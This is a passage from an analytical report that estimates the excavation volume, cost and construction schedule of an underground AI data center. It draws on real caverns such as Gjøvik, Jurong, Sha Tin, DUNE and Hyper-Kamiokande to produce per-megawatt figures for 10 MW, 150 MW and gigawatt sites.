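The central estimate for a gigawatt comes to 200,000 square metres of floor, about the area of 28 football pitches. Nobody could dig that as one room, because the roof has to stand up. The developers of the Q-system, the scale for grading rock, also proposed a rule for the widest opening that would stay up with no support at all:

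span in metres = 2 × ESR × Q^0.4

ESR is a safety factor of about 1 for a power station or another important cavern. At that value, fairly good rock with a Q of 10 can span 5 metres without support, and excellent rock with a Q of 100 can span nearly 13 metres. Neither span is wide enough for a useful data hall, so crews would have to bolt the roof almost anywhere.

With enough bolts, the roof can be far wider. The Gjøvik Olympic Cavern Hall in Norway, which hosted ice hockey at the 1994 Winter Olympics, is 62 metres wide, 91 metres long and 25 metres high. Crews removed about 140,000 cubic metres of rock to build it. The gneiss has many cracks, with an average Q of roughly 10, so the hall is about twelve times as wide as the rule would allow without support. Crews held the roof with 6-metre steel bolts, 12-metre cables and about 10 centimetres of sprayed concrete, and it sank by less than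 a centimetre.

Gjøvik shows that a very wide hall doesn't need perfect rock. It is a weaker guide to what builders could do at depth, because it has only 25 to 50 metres of rock above it. The sideways stress in the hill was also unusually high for such a shallow site, which helped by squeezing the blocks of the roof together. The newer cavern dug for Japan's Hyper-Kamiokande physics experiment shows that a wide span is possible at greater depth. It is 69 metres across and lies about 600 metres below a mountaintop, but it is round with a domed roof, a stronger shape than a long hall.

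A data center would gain little from a hall as wide as Gjøvik's. Gjøvik's floor of 5,600 square metres would hold an estimated 28 MW at 200 square metres per megawatt. A wide roof needs a tall arch, so each megawatt would take 5,000 cubic metres of hall, compared with 1,600 in a hall 8 metres high. Most of the extra volume would be empty space above the racks unless the builder added more floors. Halls 20 to 30 metres wide are a more natural choice, and hydropower engineers have built many caverns of about that width.

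### Pillars, length and stacked floors

Builders have to leave a pillar of rock between parallel halls to carry the weight that the excavated rock used to support. Designers commonly start with a pillar about as wide as the halls, and make it wider in weak rock or at great depth. Pillars spread the site out, which lengthens the tunnels, pipes and cables, but they don't add to the volume of the halls.

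One possible layout for a gigawatt has 20 halls of 50 MW, each 25 metres wide and 400 metres long, with 25-metre pillars between them. Together they cover about 1,000 by 400 metres, or 0.4 square kilometres, and all of that has to be usable rock. A fault zone across the middle could force the builder to leave a gap or shorten several halls. The 150 MW site needs only three such halls, and the 10 MW site needs one that is 80 metres long, so they can fit in many more places.

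Halls of this length are well within what engineers have built. The Baihetan hydropower station in southwest China has two machine halls, one in each side of the valley. Each is 438 metres long, up to 34 metres wide and 89 metres high, and contains eight one-gigawatt turbines. A single floor of that size would hold an estimated 74 MW of computing. Baihetan's builders excavated roughly 25 million cubic metres of rock underground for the halls and all the other tunnels and chambers. That is about ten times the central estimate for a gigawatt data center and almost three times the high estimate. The volume of rock alone therefore wouldn't prevent a state with a large construction industry from building a gigawatt data center.

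A tall machine hall could also hold several floors of computers. Ten floors, each 8 metres high, would fit inside one Baihetan hall and give an estimated 740 MW, before allowing for the space taken up by columns, lifts and pipes. Two halls would then be enough for a gigawatt. Stacking doesn't greatly reduce the volume of rock to dig out, since every floor still needs its own height, but it needs fewer pillars and connecting tunnels, and more of the digging is done in benches, which is cheaper. The drawbacks are the high walls, the extra structure, the weight of the racks (a full GB200 rack weighs well over a tonne) and the risk of a leak on one floor dripping onto the computers below. Two or three floors may be a better compromise than ten.

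### How far the cables reach

The 50-metre reach of the usual optical links also limits the layout. NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure*, a guide to preparing computer rooms for its equipment, applies that limit to the whole cable run, including the climb to the overhead tray and the drop at the other end. Allowing 3 metres for each vertical part leaves 44 metres of horizontal cable, which follows trays that turn at right angles. In a hall 25 metres wide, a switch in the middle can reach an estimated 1,900 square metres of floor. That area holds about 27 MW of computers if it contains only racks, aisles and their cooling units, at 69 square metres per megawatt. If the batteries and switchboards share the floor, at 200 square metres per megawatt, it holds less than 10 MW.

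It therefore makes sense to put the racks together and move the power equipment to the ends of the hall or into a smaller cavern next door. Surface designs are moving the same way. DataCenterNews reports that in Schneider Electric's plan for the next generation of racks, groups of AI racks share central network, storage and support racks. The 10 MW site could keep all its links short. The larger sites need more expensive long-range links between halls, which are already common between buildings on surface campuses. Cable length affects the price and layout of a large site more than its maximum size.

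### What denser racks change

Racks are getting denser quickly. NVIDIA lists a maximum design power of 227 kilowatts for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200. Data Center Dynamics, in *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, reported that NVIDIA planned a 600-kilowatt rack called Kyber for the second half of 2027. A version on display in 2026 appeared to have half as many GPUs as originally planned, so the final figure may be closer to 300 kilowatts.

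Raising the power of each rack from 132 to 600 kilowatts cuts the floor area the racks need per megawatt by more than three-quarters. The transformers, switchboards, batteries, pumps and heat exchangers still need about the same area, because the amount of this equipment depends on total power. In the central estimate, it and the other support rooms take up 131 of the 200 square metres.

The next table estimates the effect with those 131 square metres held fixed and 5.3 square metres of hall per rack, including its share of the aisles, as in the GB200 design. The liquid-cooled rows include one network rack per GPU rack, and Kyber also has a second cabinet for its power equipment. The H100 row uses the mix of 40-kilowatt and 15-kilowatt air-cooled racks from an older plan, Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 99*. Rock volumes use the central values for height and tunnel share.

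| GPU rack | Power per rack | Computer hall per MW | All floor per MW | Rock per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, air-cooled | 40 kW | 150 m² | 280 m² | 3,400 m³ |
| GB200 | 132 kW | 69 m² | 200 m² | 2,400 m³ |
| Vera Rubin | 227 kW | 43 m² | 174 m² | 2,100 m³ |
| Kyber, as first planned | 600 kW | 26 m² | 157 m² | 1,900 m³ |

A rack with more than four times the power of a GB200 reduces the rock excavated per megawatt by only about a fifth. The same older plan includes a room for 73-kilowatt liquid-cooled racks, which offers a rough check on the method. That room has 88 square metres of hall per megawatt, compared with 69 in the GB200 plan. GPU racks became 80% more powerful between the two designs, but the hall area per megawatt fell by only 22%, partly because the network racks became less dense.

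Rack ratings can also exaggerate the savings. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 556 racks, into 100 MW of site power, which is about 180 kilowatts per rack, including cooling. Its software shares power among the racks, assuming they won't all need their maximum at once. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for every 16 racks, or more than 300 kilowatts each. One megawatt could therefore supply anywhere from about three to nearly six GPU racks, depending on how cautious the designer is.

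The power rooms may eventually shrink somewhat. NVIDIA intends to supply Kyber racks with 800-volt direct current, which allows thinner conductors and fewer conversions between the grid and the chip, though some of the equipment moves into the cabinet beside the rack. Current plans still include a large overhead for cooling and electrical losses. A Vera Rubin design that Siemens (2026) developed with partners has 136 MW of facility capacity for 100 MW of IT load, which is close to the ratio of 1.4 assumed for the reference sites.

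Newer chips save much more rock by doing more computing per megawatt. By NVIDIA's figures for 8-bit arithmetic, one Rubin GPU equals nearly nine H100s, so 100 MW of site power can run Rubin GPUs equivalent to about 354,000 H100s. A Rubin site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would draw 28 MW and require digging out at most an estimated 60,000 cubic metres of rock, at 2,100 cubic metres per megawatt. With H100s in air-cooled racks, the same computing power would need 150 MW and about 510,000 cubic metres. A state limited to a stockpile of old chips would therefore have to dig out more than eight times as much rock for the same computing power as one that could get the newest chips.

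## What excavation costs per megawatt

At the central estimate of 2,400 cubic metres of rock per megawatt, each $100 increase in the price per cubic metre adds $0.24 million per megawatt. Owners of large caverns usually publish only a contract value or a total project budget, which may also cover pumps, roads or sewers. Singapore and Hong Kong have each released enough detail about one project to allow a reasonable estimate of the price per cubic metre, and both projects are about the size of the caverns needed for a gigawatt data center.

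Prices per cubic metre are estimates in 2026 US dollars unless the text gives another currency or year. Currency conversions use rates of 1.27 Singapore dollars and 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, and prices are adjusted for US consumer price inflation since the contract date or the middle of construction.

### Jurong Rock Caverns

Singapore stores oil in five caverns under Jurong Island. JTC, the state agency that develops industrial land, owns the caverns and began planning them in 2001. It gives their depth as 130 metres beneath the seabed. According to JTC's *A sight to behold*, they hold 1.47 million cubic metres of crude oil and other liquids and free about 60 hectares of surface land.

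JTC first expected the Jurong caverns to cost S$700 million. By 2009 the figure had risen 34% to S$940 million (Wild Singapore News, *Hard work ahead at Jurong cavern*, 2009). About S$50 million of that went to the Japanese firm Sato-Kogyo for two shafts, each 132 metres deep and at least 18 metres across, and the first short galleries at the bottom. The other S$890 million was for the main works, according to Tan's *JTC contracts Hyundai Engineering to build underground oil storage* (2009). When the caverns opened in 2014, the reported cost was S$950 million, 1% above the 2009 figure. Nearly all the known increase therefore came before the main contractor started work, but three of the five caverns were still unfinished at the opening, so later bills could have raised the total.

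The volume of rock is less certain than the cost. Lim (2014) reports JTC's figure of 3.5 million cubic metres, while *Jurong Rock Cavern*, by Amberg Engineering, which checked the design, gives about 3 million. Dividing the S$950 million cost by these volumes gives S$271 to S$317 per cubic metre, or about $300 to $350 in 2026 dollars. This covers the whole project, so the digging alone must have cost somewhat less.

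Less than half of the excavated space at Jurong stores oil. The rest is access tunnels, operating tunnels and water curtain galleries, where engineers inject water into the surrounding rock so that the water pressure keeps the oil in. A data center wouldn't need those galleries, but Jurong's ratio of other space to storage is at least 1:1, which matches the high assumption for tunnels and shafts in the volume estimates (100%) rather than the central one (50%). Applying Jurong's ratio to the central case would raise the rock excavated per megawatt from 2,400 to about 3,300 cubic metres.

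Jurong's price is also for a rougher finish than computers need. Oil caverns are designed to let groundwater seep in, and pumps remove it from beneath the oil, but in a data hall the water would drip onto the racks.

### The Sha Tin caverns

Hong Kong is moving a sewage treatment works from the waterfront at Sha Tin into a nearby hill to free 28 hectares of land. The Drainage Services Department's *Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works to caverns* describes a complex that covers about 14 hectares and has a volume of about 2.3 million cubic metres. That volume is within 5% of the central estimate for a gigawatt data center.

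The 2.3 million cubic metres appears to be the volume of solid rock removed. Granite weighs about 2.65 tonnes per cubic metre, so that volume would weigh 6.1 million tonnes. *Proposed creation of one permanent post of Chief Engineer* (2020), a funding paper from the Development Bureau and Drainage Services Department, gives a similar figure of 6.31 million tonnes for the construction waste expected from this stage of the work.

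The main caverns contract was worth about HK$4,221 million ($541 million), according to the Drainage Services Department's *DSD awarded Contract No. DC/2020/05* (2021). It also covers a secondary access tunnel, a ventilation shaft and tunnel, work on the slopes around the entrances, and pipes for the treated water. The full price works out to HK$1,835 ($235) per cubic metre of all the rock excavated, or about $285 after adjusting for inflation since the contract was signed in July 2021.

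The government's budget implies a much higher price, about $785 per cubic metre. But the HK$14,076.5 million that legislators approved for this stage also covers a new pumping station, 4.6 kilometres of sewage mains and changes to six older pumping stations. The Hong Kong government's *Capital Works Reserve Fund* shows HK$3,140 million spent by March 2025 and forecasts another HK$1,686 million over the following two years. Total spending would then be about a third of the approved sum, at roughly the time the caverns contract is due to end. The sewerage work continues until 2031, and contractors may still submit large claims, but nothing in the accounts suggests that the digging will cost close to $785 per cubic metre.

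The other stages show how much else a working cavern needs:

| Stage at Sha Tin | Approved budget |
|---|---|
| Investigation and design | HK$638 million |
| Site preparation and main access tunnel | HK$2,078 million |
| Main caverns and sewerage | HK$14,077 million |
| Entrance buildings and ventilation | HK$3,124 million |
| Treatment plant and clearing the old site | HK$12,930 million |
| **Total** | **HK$32,846 million ($4.2 billion)** |

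The main caverns contract is 13% of this total. In January 2026, the department signed five contracts worth about HK$9.4 billion for the treatment plant (*Contracts signed for DSD's Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works*, 2026). The plant will therefore cost more than twice as much as excavating the caverns.

Kao's *Hong Kong sewage plant to move into caverns in 11-year plan* reported an early official estimate of HK$30 billion, "if not more", for the whole Sha Tin project. By 2020, officials expected it to cost HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion, and some legislators questioned whether 28 hectares of land was worth that much. The approved budgets now total less than HK$33 billion, partly because the final stage was approved at HK$12.9 billion, down from the HK$15.6 billion officials estimated in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works to caverns*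 (2024). The project has so far avoided the overrun that legislators feared, though much of the work remains.

### Why prices differ

Norway's underground hockey hall at Gjøvik, a smaller example, cost about 135 million kroner, or $19 million, when it opened in 1993. Crews excavated 140,000 cubic metres of rock, so the hall cost about $310 per cubic metre in today's money. That includes the seats, the ice rink and everything else in the hall, so the excavation alone must have cost much less. The Norwegian crews worked in hard rock and had long experience with hydroelectric caverns.

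New York is at the other extreme. In 2011 its transit authority awarded a contract of about $300 million for the cavern of the 86th Street subway station in Manhattan. The cavern is roughly 300 metres long and 20 metres wide, with a volume on the order of 100,000 cubic metres, so the price was over $4,000 per cubic metre in 2026 dollars. That price also included shafts and heavy structural work in crowded streets. Excavation under a remote American mountain should be much cheaper, but a secret program in the United States would still have to pay American wages.

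| Project | Rock | Estimated price per m³ | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gjøvik, Norway | 140,000 m³ | $310 | The finished hall |
| Jurong, Singapore | 3 to 3.5 million m³ | $300 to $350 | The whole project |
| Sha Tin, Hong Kong | 2.3 million m³ | $285 | Digging, a shaft and short tunnels |
| 86th Street, New York | about 100,000 m³ | over $4,000 | Digging, shafts and structural work |

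Excavation probably costs less in mainland China than in Hong Kong. A branch of China State Construction, a mainland state-owned company, leads the joint venture digging the Sha Tin caverns, so firms with the necessary skills already work on both sides of the border. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of building a surface data center in China at about 60% of the US cost. If the same ratio held between mainland and Hong Kong excavation, the Sha Tin price would fall to about $170. This is a guess based on a different kind of building, but cheaper labour would lower the price.

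Jurong's price is only slightly higher than Sha Tin's, although its rock is worse and rock quality should matter a great deal. Sha Tin is in hard granite with no obvious weak zones, according to The Standard's *New technologies in use in the relocation of sewage treatment works*. Jurong is in layers of sandstone, mudstone and other sedimentary rock that Amberg Engineering describes as severely folded and faulted. It is also deeper and lies under the sea, and crews must lift the spoil through shafts. Singapore's builders employ many low-paid migrant workers, which probably offsets some of the difficulty. Both projects are also big enough to spread the cost of machines and access over millions of cubic metres.

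Poor rock raises the cost of excavation mainly by slowing the crew, because the builder keeps paying for labor and machines during the extra bolting and grouting. The effect of depth on cost comes mainly from access, water pressure and rock stress, so a hall deep inside a mountain can cost less to reach than a shallower one below flat ground.

Disposing of spoil costs less than one might expect from its volume. At Sha Tin, officials planned to reuse about 80% of the waste on other construction sites, and JTC intended to use Jurong's rock for land reclamation. Sending rock to a public fill site in Hong Kong costs HK$71 a tonne, or about $24 per cubic metre of solid granite. Trucking it 50 kilometres at an assumed 15 cents per tonne-kilometre would add about $20 per cubic metre.

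### Price times volume

The worked estimates use $300 per cubic metre as the central price, close to the Asian projects. The low price of $150 is for good rock, easy access and cheap labour or very experienced crews. The high price of $1,000 is for wet or broken rock, high wages or a difficult site. Combining each price with the low, central and high volumes gives these estimates for excavation per megawatt of IT load:

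| Rock per MW | At $150 per m³ | At $300 | At $1,000 | At $4,000 (Manhattan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 m³ | $0.12 million | $0.23 million | $0.78 million | $3.1 million |
| 2,400 m³ | $0.36 million | $0.72 million | $2.4 million | $9.6 million |
| 9,000 m³ | $1.35 million | $2.7 million | $9 million | $36 million |

For the reference sites, the low estimate takes both the low volume and the low price, and the high estimate takes both high values:

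| Site | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | $1.2 million | $7.2 million | $90 million |
| 150 MW | $18 million | $108 million | $1.35 billion |
| 1,000 MW | $117 million | $720 million | $9 billion |

The Sha Tin contract gives some support to the central figure for a gigawatt, since the contractor agreed to remove almost the same volume for $541 million, or about $650 million in 2026 dollars. No similar contract supports the figure for the 10 MW site, which is probably too low. A long ramp would raise the excavated volume at that site from 24,000 to 64,000 cubic metres and the cost to $19 million. Jurong's two shafts and starting galleries cost about $55 million in 2026 dollars, which would add less than $0.4 million per megawatt at 150 MW but $5.5 million per megawatt at 10 MW. A small site could use narrower shafts, but they would still cost more than a fifteenth as much,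 because people, equipment and air have to pass through them.

### What a surface data center costs

*Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina et al., 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, puts the cost of an AI data center without its computers, which it calls the "shell alone", at between $8 million and $14 million per megawatt. GPUs and servers bring the total to between $21 million and $31 million. The shell figure almost certainly includes power and cooling, because the memorandum estimates that physical and electrical infrastructure makes up 30% to 50% of a data center's total cost, and the shell's share of the totals falls within that range.

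ChinaTalk gives a similar $8 million to $12 million for construction in the United States and $5.5 million to $6.5 million in China, where labour is cheaper and building is faster. It then prices the computers for a 400 MW site under three sets of assumptions:

| Computers | Cost for 400 MW | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 racks in the United States | $5.6 billion | $14 million |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 systems in China | $4.2 billion | $10 million |
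| Nvidia H200 servers in China | $13.8 billion | $35 million |

The Huawei systems cost less per megawatt because they use so much power that fewer fit in each megawatt, and they would do only about half as much training work as the GB200 racks. ChinaTalk warns that real hardware prices are secret and vary widely. One reader commented that Nvidia's chief executive usually quotes $40 billion to $60 billion for a whole gigawatt site, so real prices may be higher than these estimates.

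The midpoints of Kohli and colleagues' ranges are $11 million per megawatt for the building with its power and cooling and $15 million for the computers, or $26 million altogether. ChinaTalk's megawatts include cooling, and Kohli and colleagues do not specify what theirs include. If both count facility power, the cost per megawatt of IT load would be up to 1.4 times higher and excavation would be a smaller share of the total. The older estimate of $21 million per megawatt for H100s, based on the price in the draft treaty, would also make excavation a smaller share.

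### When digging stops being cheap

The central excavation cost of $0.72 million per megawatt is about 3% of the $26 million total cost. A slightly higher chip price could add as much to the cost of a surface data center. In China, at $170 per cubic metre for excavation and $6 million per megawatt for construction, digging would cost about $0.4 million per megawatt, or 7% of the construction cost and a smaller share of the total.

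The answer changes if much more rock must be excavated. The next table estimates the price per cubic metre at which excavation would cost as much as each of three amounts: 10% of the whole surface cost, the cost of the surface building, and the cost of the computers.

| Rock per MW | 10% of surface total ($2.6 million) | Surface building ($11 million) | Computers ($15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
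| 780 m³ | $3,300 | $14,100 | $19,200 |
| 2,400 m³ | $1,100 | $4,600 | $6,300 |
| 9,000 m³ | $290 | $1,200 | $1,700 |

With a compact layout, digging costs little at almost any price per cubic metre outside Manhattan. At the central volume, it becomes a noticeable expense above about $1,100 per cubic metre, three to four times the price at Jurong or Sha Tin. For a roomy site that also buries its generators and cooling plant, digging crosses the 10% line at ordinary Asian prices. At $1,000 per cubic metre, the price assumed for bad rock, digging such a site would cost $9 million per megawatt, about four-fifths as much as the surface building. Cavern size is therefore a bigger financial risk than the contractor's rate per cubic metre, although the builder has more control over the size.

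A state with a poor supply of chips may have to excavate more space per megawatt. Air-cooled H100s need about 3,400 cubic metres per megawatt, compared with 2,400 for GB200 racks. Using H100s would raise the central estimate of the digging cost to about $1 million per megawatt, which is still small compared with the price of the chips, particularly if an agreement has made them scarce.

### The costs outside the digging price

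Sha Tin shows how misleading a low price per cubic metre can be. Site preparation, a main access tunnel only 350 metres long, hillside retaining walls and 500 metres of road had cost HK$1,032 million ($132 million) by March 2025, according to the Hong Kong Treasury's *Capital Works Reserve Fund*. The Drainage Services Department's *Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works to Caverns* lists the contract for ventilation and ancillary buildings at HK$2,331 million ($299 million). APAC Outlook's *AECOM Awarded US$130 Million Contract for Cavern Sewage Treament Works in HK* puts design and site supervision by the engineering firm AECOM at $130 million.

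Together these come to about $560 million, slightly more than the main caverns contract. Some of this spending would not apply to a data center, because sewage needs strong ventilation to contain the smell and AECOM's work covers the treatment plant as well as the caverns. But a buried data center still needs a large airflow for fire safety and its crew, and a state wanting protection from bombs would need stronger entrances. It therefore seems reasonable to budget as much for access, ventilation and engineering as for the digging.

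Lining the hall would cost $0.15 million to $0.3 million per megawatt, at an assumed $500 to $1,000 per square metre for a waterproof sheet and cast concrete. A hall 25 metres wide has roughly 1.5 square metres of roof and wall for every square metre of floor, or about 300 square metres per megawatt at the central estimate of floor area. In good rock, an inner building with a drip-proof roof might cost less than lining.

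Each blast door is expensive, but a site needs only a few. Four doors at an assumed $5 million each would add $2 million per megawatt at the 10 MW site, about $0.13 million at 150 MW and $0.02 million at a gigawatt.

Installing the equipment underground could add more to the cost than any of these. A buried data center still needs nearly everything in the $11 million surface figure, since walls and a roof are a small part of it. Crews have to bring transformers, pipes and racks through a few tunnels, share those tunnels with other trades, and follow stricter fire and ventilation rules. If this raises the cost of construction and fit-out by 20%, it adds $2.2 million per megawatt, three times the central estimate for digging. The 20% is an assumption, and it can't be checked against Sha Tin because nobody has published the price of an identical treatment plant on the surface. A moderate error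 in this assumption would change the total more than a large error in the price of blasting.

Secrecy would raise the cost, but it is the hardest item to price, and no published project gives a reliable percentage. Open tenders helped Hong Kong attract contractors and suppliers from the mainland and overseas, while a covert project would have to choose among a few trusted firms and vet their workers. It would also lose early public scrutiny, which often exposes mistakes in an estimate.

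### Overruns

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates governments had when they decided to build. Bridges and tunnels cost an average of 34% more than estimated, after adjustment for inflation. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, used a larger collection of projects and found an average overrun of 37% for tunnels. Among the tunnel projects, 28% went over budget by at least half, and those cost about twice their budgets.

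Jurong's 34% increase is typical by this standard, and some projects, such as Sha Tin, do better. Tunnels carry a special risk because boreholes sample only a tiny fraction of the rock, so crews may discover a fault or a flooded crack after the owner has paid for access, machines and half the digging. At that point, paying more to finish is usually cheaper than starting again elsewhere.

The cost overrun figure for tunnels is a better central assumption for a covert data center than the 238% average overrun that Flyvbjerg and Gardner found for nuclear storage projects. A covert data center may resemble a nuclear waste store more than a road tunnel, since both have unusual security demands and few precedents. But much of the nuclear overrun probably comes from licensing and political disputes that a secret military project would avoid.

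### The extra cost of going underground

The next table estimates the extra cost over a surface site, in millions of dollars per megawatt of IT load. It uses $300 per cubic metre, central volumes and the assumptions above, except that the 10 MW site has the long ramp. It applies the average tunnel overrun of 37% to every item.

| | 10 MW | 150 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging | 1.92 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
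| Access works, ventilation and engineering | 1.92 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Lining and waterproofing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Blast doors | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Harder installation | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Total before overruns | 8.24 | 3.97 | 3.86 |
| **Total with overruns** | **11.3** | **5.4** | **5.3** |
| Increase over a $26 million surface site | 43% | 21% | 20% |

Going underground would add about $113 million to the cost of the 10 MW site, $0.8 billion at 150 MW and $5.3 billion at 1 GW. The percentage increase is highest for the 10 MW site, though many governments could afford the $113 million. Digging alone accounts for less than a fifth of the extra cost at the larger sites.

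The cost could exceed the estimate by much more than it could fall below it. At 150 MW, building underground might add about $1.5 million per megawatt for a compact site in good rock with a 10% installation penalty and no overrun. With high excavation volumes and prices, a full concrete lining, a 50% installation penalty and the average overrun, it would add about $33 million per megawatt, and the site would cost more than twice as much as one on the surface.

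## How long the digging takes

A buried 150 MW site would take an estimated three years to build, and a gigawatt site about six. Spending more speeds up the work only to a point, because each digging face has room for one team at a time and all the rock has to be hauled out through a few tunnels or shafts.

### From one blast to a month's work

The time needed to excavate the halls is

months of digging = volume ÷ (faces × cubic metres per face per month)

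The access works come before this and the fit-out after it, so both add to the total.

The volume of rock dug from a face each month depends on the area blasted, the advance per round and the number of rounds. Crews digging Japan's Hyper-Kamiokande cavern advanced 3 to 4 metres per round (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026, *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern*). If crews dig a wide data hall in strips 10 metres across and 8 metres high, a 3.5-metre round breaks 280 cubic metres of rock. One round a day for 25 working days a month would produce an estimated 7,000 cubic metres.

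Few crews keep that up, mainly because installing rock support takes time. In the caverns for the DUNE experiment in South Dakota, miners installed just over 100,000 bolts, or one for every 2.3 cubic metres of rock, based on the excavation manager's totals in *Colossal Caverns* (Gemelli, 2024). Clearing blast fumes also takes time, but the Hyper-Kamiokande crews avoided most of that wait by working two shifts and blasting at the changeover.

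### DUNE: a mile down an old shaft

Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, is building the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE) 1,480 metres below the town of Lead, in a gold mine that closed in 2002. Two of its three caverns are each about 145 metres long, 20 metres wide and 28 metres high. The third, for utilities, is 190 metres long but only 11 metres high. All three are about as wide as a practical data hall.

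Crews spent years preparing the shaft and the rock-handling equipment before they dug any caverns. In 2012 they began replacing the rusted steel in the mine's Ross Shaft, which had to stay in use throughout. This job took five years according to Lambertson's *South Dakota's DUNE Project* (2021), and seven according to Fermilab's *LBNF pre-excavation work*. In November 2018 the project hired Kiewit and Alberici to prepare for the excavation. The contractors restored the rock crusher, built a loading station at the bottom of the shaft and put up a conveyor 1.3 kilometres long to carry rock to an old open pit. Kiewit reports that the shaft's cage could carry only 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes) of material and took 15 to 20 minutes to reach a work station.

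*Fermi Long Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF) Far Site Conventional Facilities (FSCF) Project* (Neidballa, 2023) values the preparation work at $205 million, about the same as the $204 million excavation contract. The contract works out to about $860 per cubic metre.

Underground blasting began in mid-2021. The excavation contractor, Thyssen Mining, had to take 11 heavy machines apart, lower the pieces down the shaft and reassemble them at the bottom. Another machine bored a ventilation shaft 3.7 metres wide and about 370 metres high between May and October. Crews then dug the connecting tunnels and the top headings of all three caverns, starting each heading with a small pilot tunnel to check the rock and groundwater. About 30 miners worked each shift in several places, according to Fermilab's *Excavation of huge caverns for DUNE particle detector is underway*.

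By February 19, 2024, crews had removed all 236,800 cubic metres of rock, about two months ahead of the target set in 2021. The estimated rates below use June 2021 as the start date and solid-rock volumes converted from the reported tonnages.

| Date | Rock removed so far (US tons) | Average rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 395,000 | 6,000 m³ a month |
| July 2023 | 550,000 | 7,500 m³ a month |
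| February 2024 | 819,600 | 11,100 m³ a month |

Crews excavating the caverns for the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment removed an average of 7,400 cubic metres of rock a month over 32 months. The first half of the rock took about 19 months and the second half 13. The work sped up because crews had finished the top headings and could blast downward in benches. Kwon (2023) reported in *Excavation of massive underground caverns for Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment halfway complete* that the managers expected the speedup.

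The number of people and machines at the bottom probably limited the pace of digging more than the mile-long hoist did. The planned loaders, for example, carried just 7 tons each. The hoist could lift about 3,000 tons a day, but crews were producing about 1,000 midway through the job and averaged about 1,300 in the final seven months. Most of the delay caused by the shaft came before the digging started.

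### Hyper-Kamiokande: a tunnel into a mountain

Hyper-Kamiokande will also detect neutrinos, using a tank of pure water under 600 metres of rock. Trucks can drive in, unlike at DUNE. The project officially started in February 2020, and engineers spent the following fiscal year on surveys, including 725 metres of boreholes and 96 metres of exploratory tunnel. Crews began the access tunnel in May 2021 and were ready to start the main cavern 18 months later, in November 2022.

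Crews excavated 479,000 cubic metres of rock for Hyper-Kamiokande, including 321,000 for the main cavern. They made the cavern's domed roof by driving a spiral tunnel up to the highest point and widening the space ring by ring. In October 2023 they started on the cylinder below, digging it in 19 benches of 3 to 4 metres each. The University of Tokyo's *Excavation of the Colossal Cavern for Hyper-Kamiokande Completed* (2025) names rock removal as a key influence on the pace of this stage. Crews had already dug a shaft 3.4 metres wide down the middle of the cylinder. They dropped the broken rock down this shaft, and trucks collected it at the bottom.

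The rock was some of the strongest in Japan and almost dry, but several thin, weak layers crossed it and moved more than the engineers had predicted. On September 27, 2024, inspectors found cracks in the sprayed concrete along one of these layers, well above the level where crews were digging. Engineers decided that a large block could slide out of the wall, so they suspended the excavation. Crews restored a tunnel for heavy equipment, put up scaffolding and installed 46 more anchors (steel cables fixed deep in the rock). Digging resumed on January 21, 2025, and ended on July 31, about six months late. The stoppage accounted for nearly four months of the delay.

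After the restart, crews had to wait about two hours after every blast for the walls to settle. They could start the next bench only after measuring almost no movement for a week. They still dug about one bench a month, the same as before the cracks appeared.

Excavation averaged 9,400 cubic metres a month over the 51 months from the start of the access tunnel. Based on the cavern's dimensions, the dome holds roughly 45,000 cubic metres and took 11 months, or about 4,000 a month. The cylinder holds roughly 275,000 and took 22 months, or 12,500 a month even with the stoppage. The dome's rate, about a third of the cylinder's, is the closer comparison for data centers because their low halls are mostly top heading. It is a conservative estimate, though, because a roof 69 metres across is much harder to support than one of 25 metres.

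Hyper-Kamiokande's overall excavation rate was only about a quarter higher than DUNE's, although DUNE is more than twice as deep and depends on a shaft. Depth and access had a much larger effect on how long each project took to reach its first cavern.

### Schedules for the three sites

At Hyper-Kamiokande's average rate, removing the central estimate of rock volume would take 38 months for a 150 MW site and 21 years for a gigawatt site. A state that wanted to build faster would have to dig at many more faces at once than either experiment did.

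The estimates below use three rates per face:

- The slow rate is 2,500 cubic metres a month, which is DUNE's average divided among its three caverns.
- The typical rate is 4,000, as in the Hyper-Kamiokande dome.
- The fast rate is 8,000, or slightly more than one 280-cubic-metre round per working day.

Crews dig the 10 MW site from one face and the 150 MW site from six, one at each end of its three halls. The gigawatt site has 12 faces, so crews work on six of its 20 halls at a time. Each site has one of the 960-metre access ramps described earlier, except the gigawatt site, which has two. The volumes in the table exclude the ramps because the access period already includes the time to dig them.

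Access takes 6 months in the fast case, 12 in the typical case and 18 in the slow case, as at Hyper-Kamiokande. In the typical case, the ramp takes about seven months at one and a half rounds a day, and the survey and portal take the other five or so. Fitting out the last halls after digging ends takes another 6 months in the fast case, 12 in the typical case and 18 in the slow case. These times are assumptions, so the totals are estimates. Each entry shows months of access, digging and fit-out.

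| Site | Rock besides ramps | Slow | Typical | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 16,000 m³ | 18 + 6 + 18 = **42** | 12 + 4 + 12 = **28** | 6 + 2 + 6 = **14** |
| 150 MW | 312,000 m³ | 18 + 21 + 18 = **57** | 12 + 13 + 12 = **37** | 6 + 7 + 6 = **19** |
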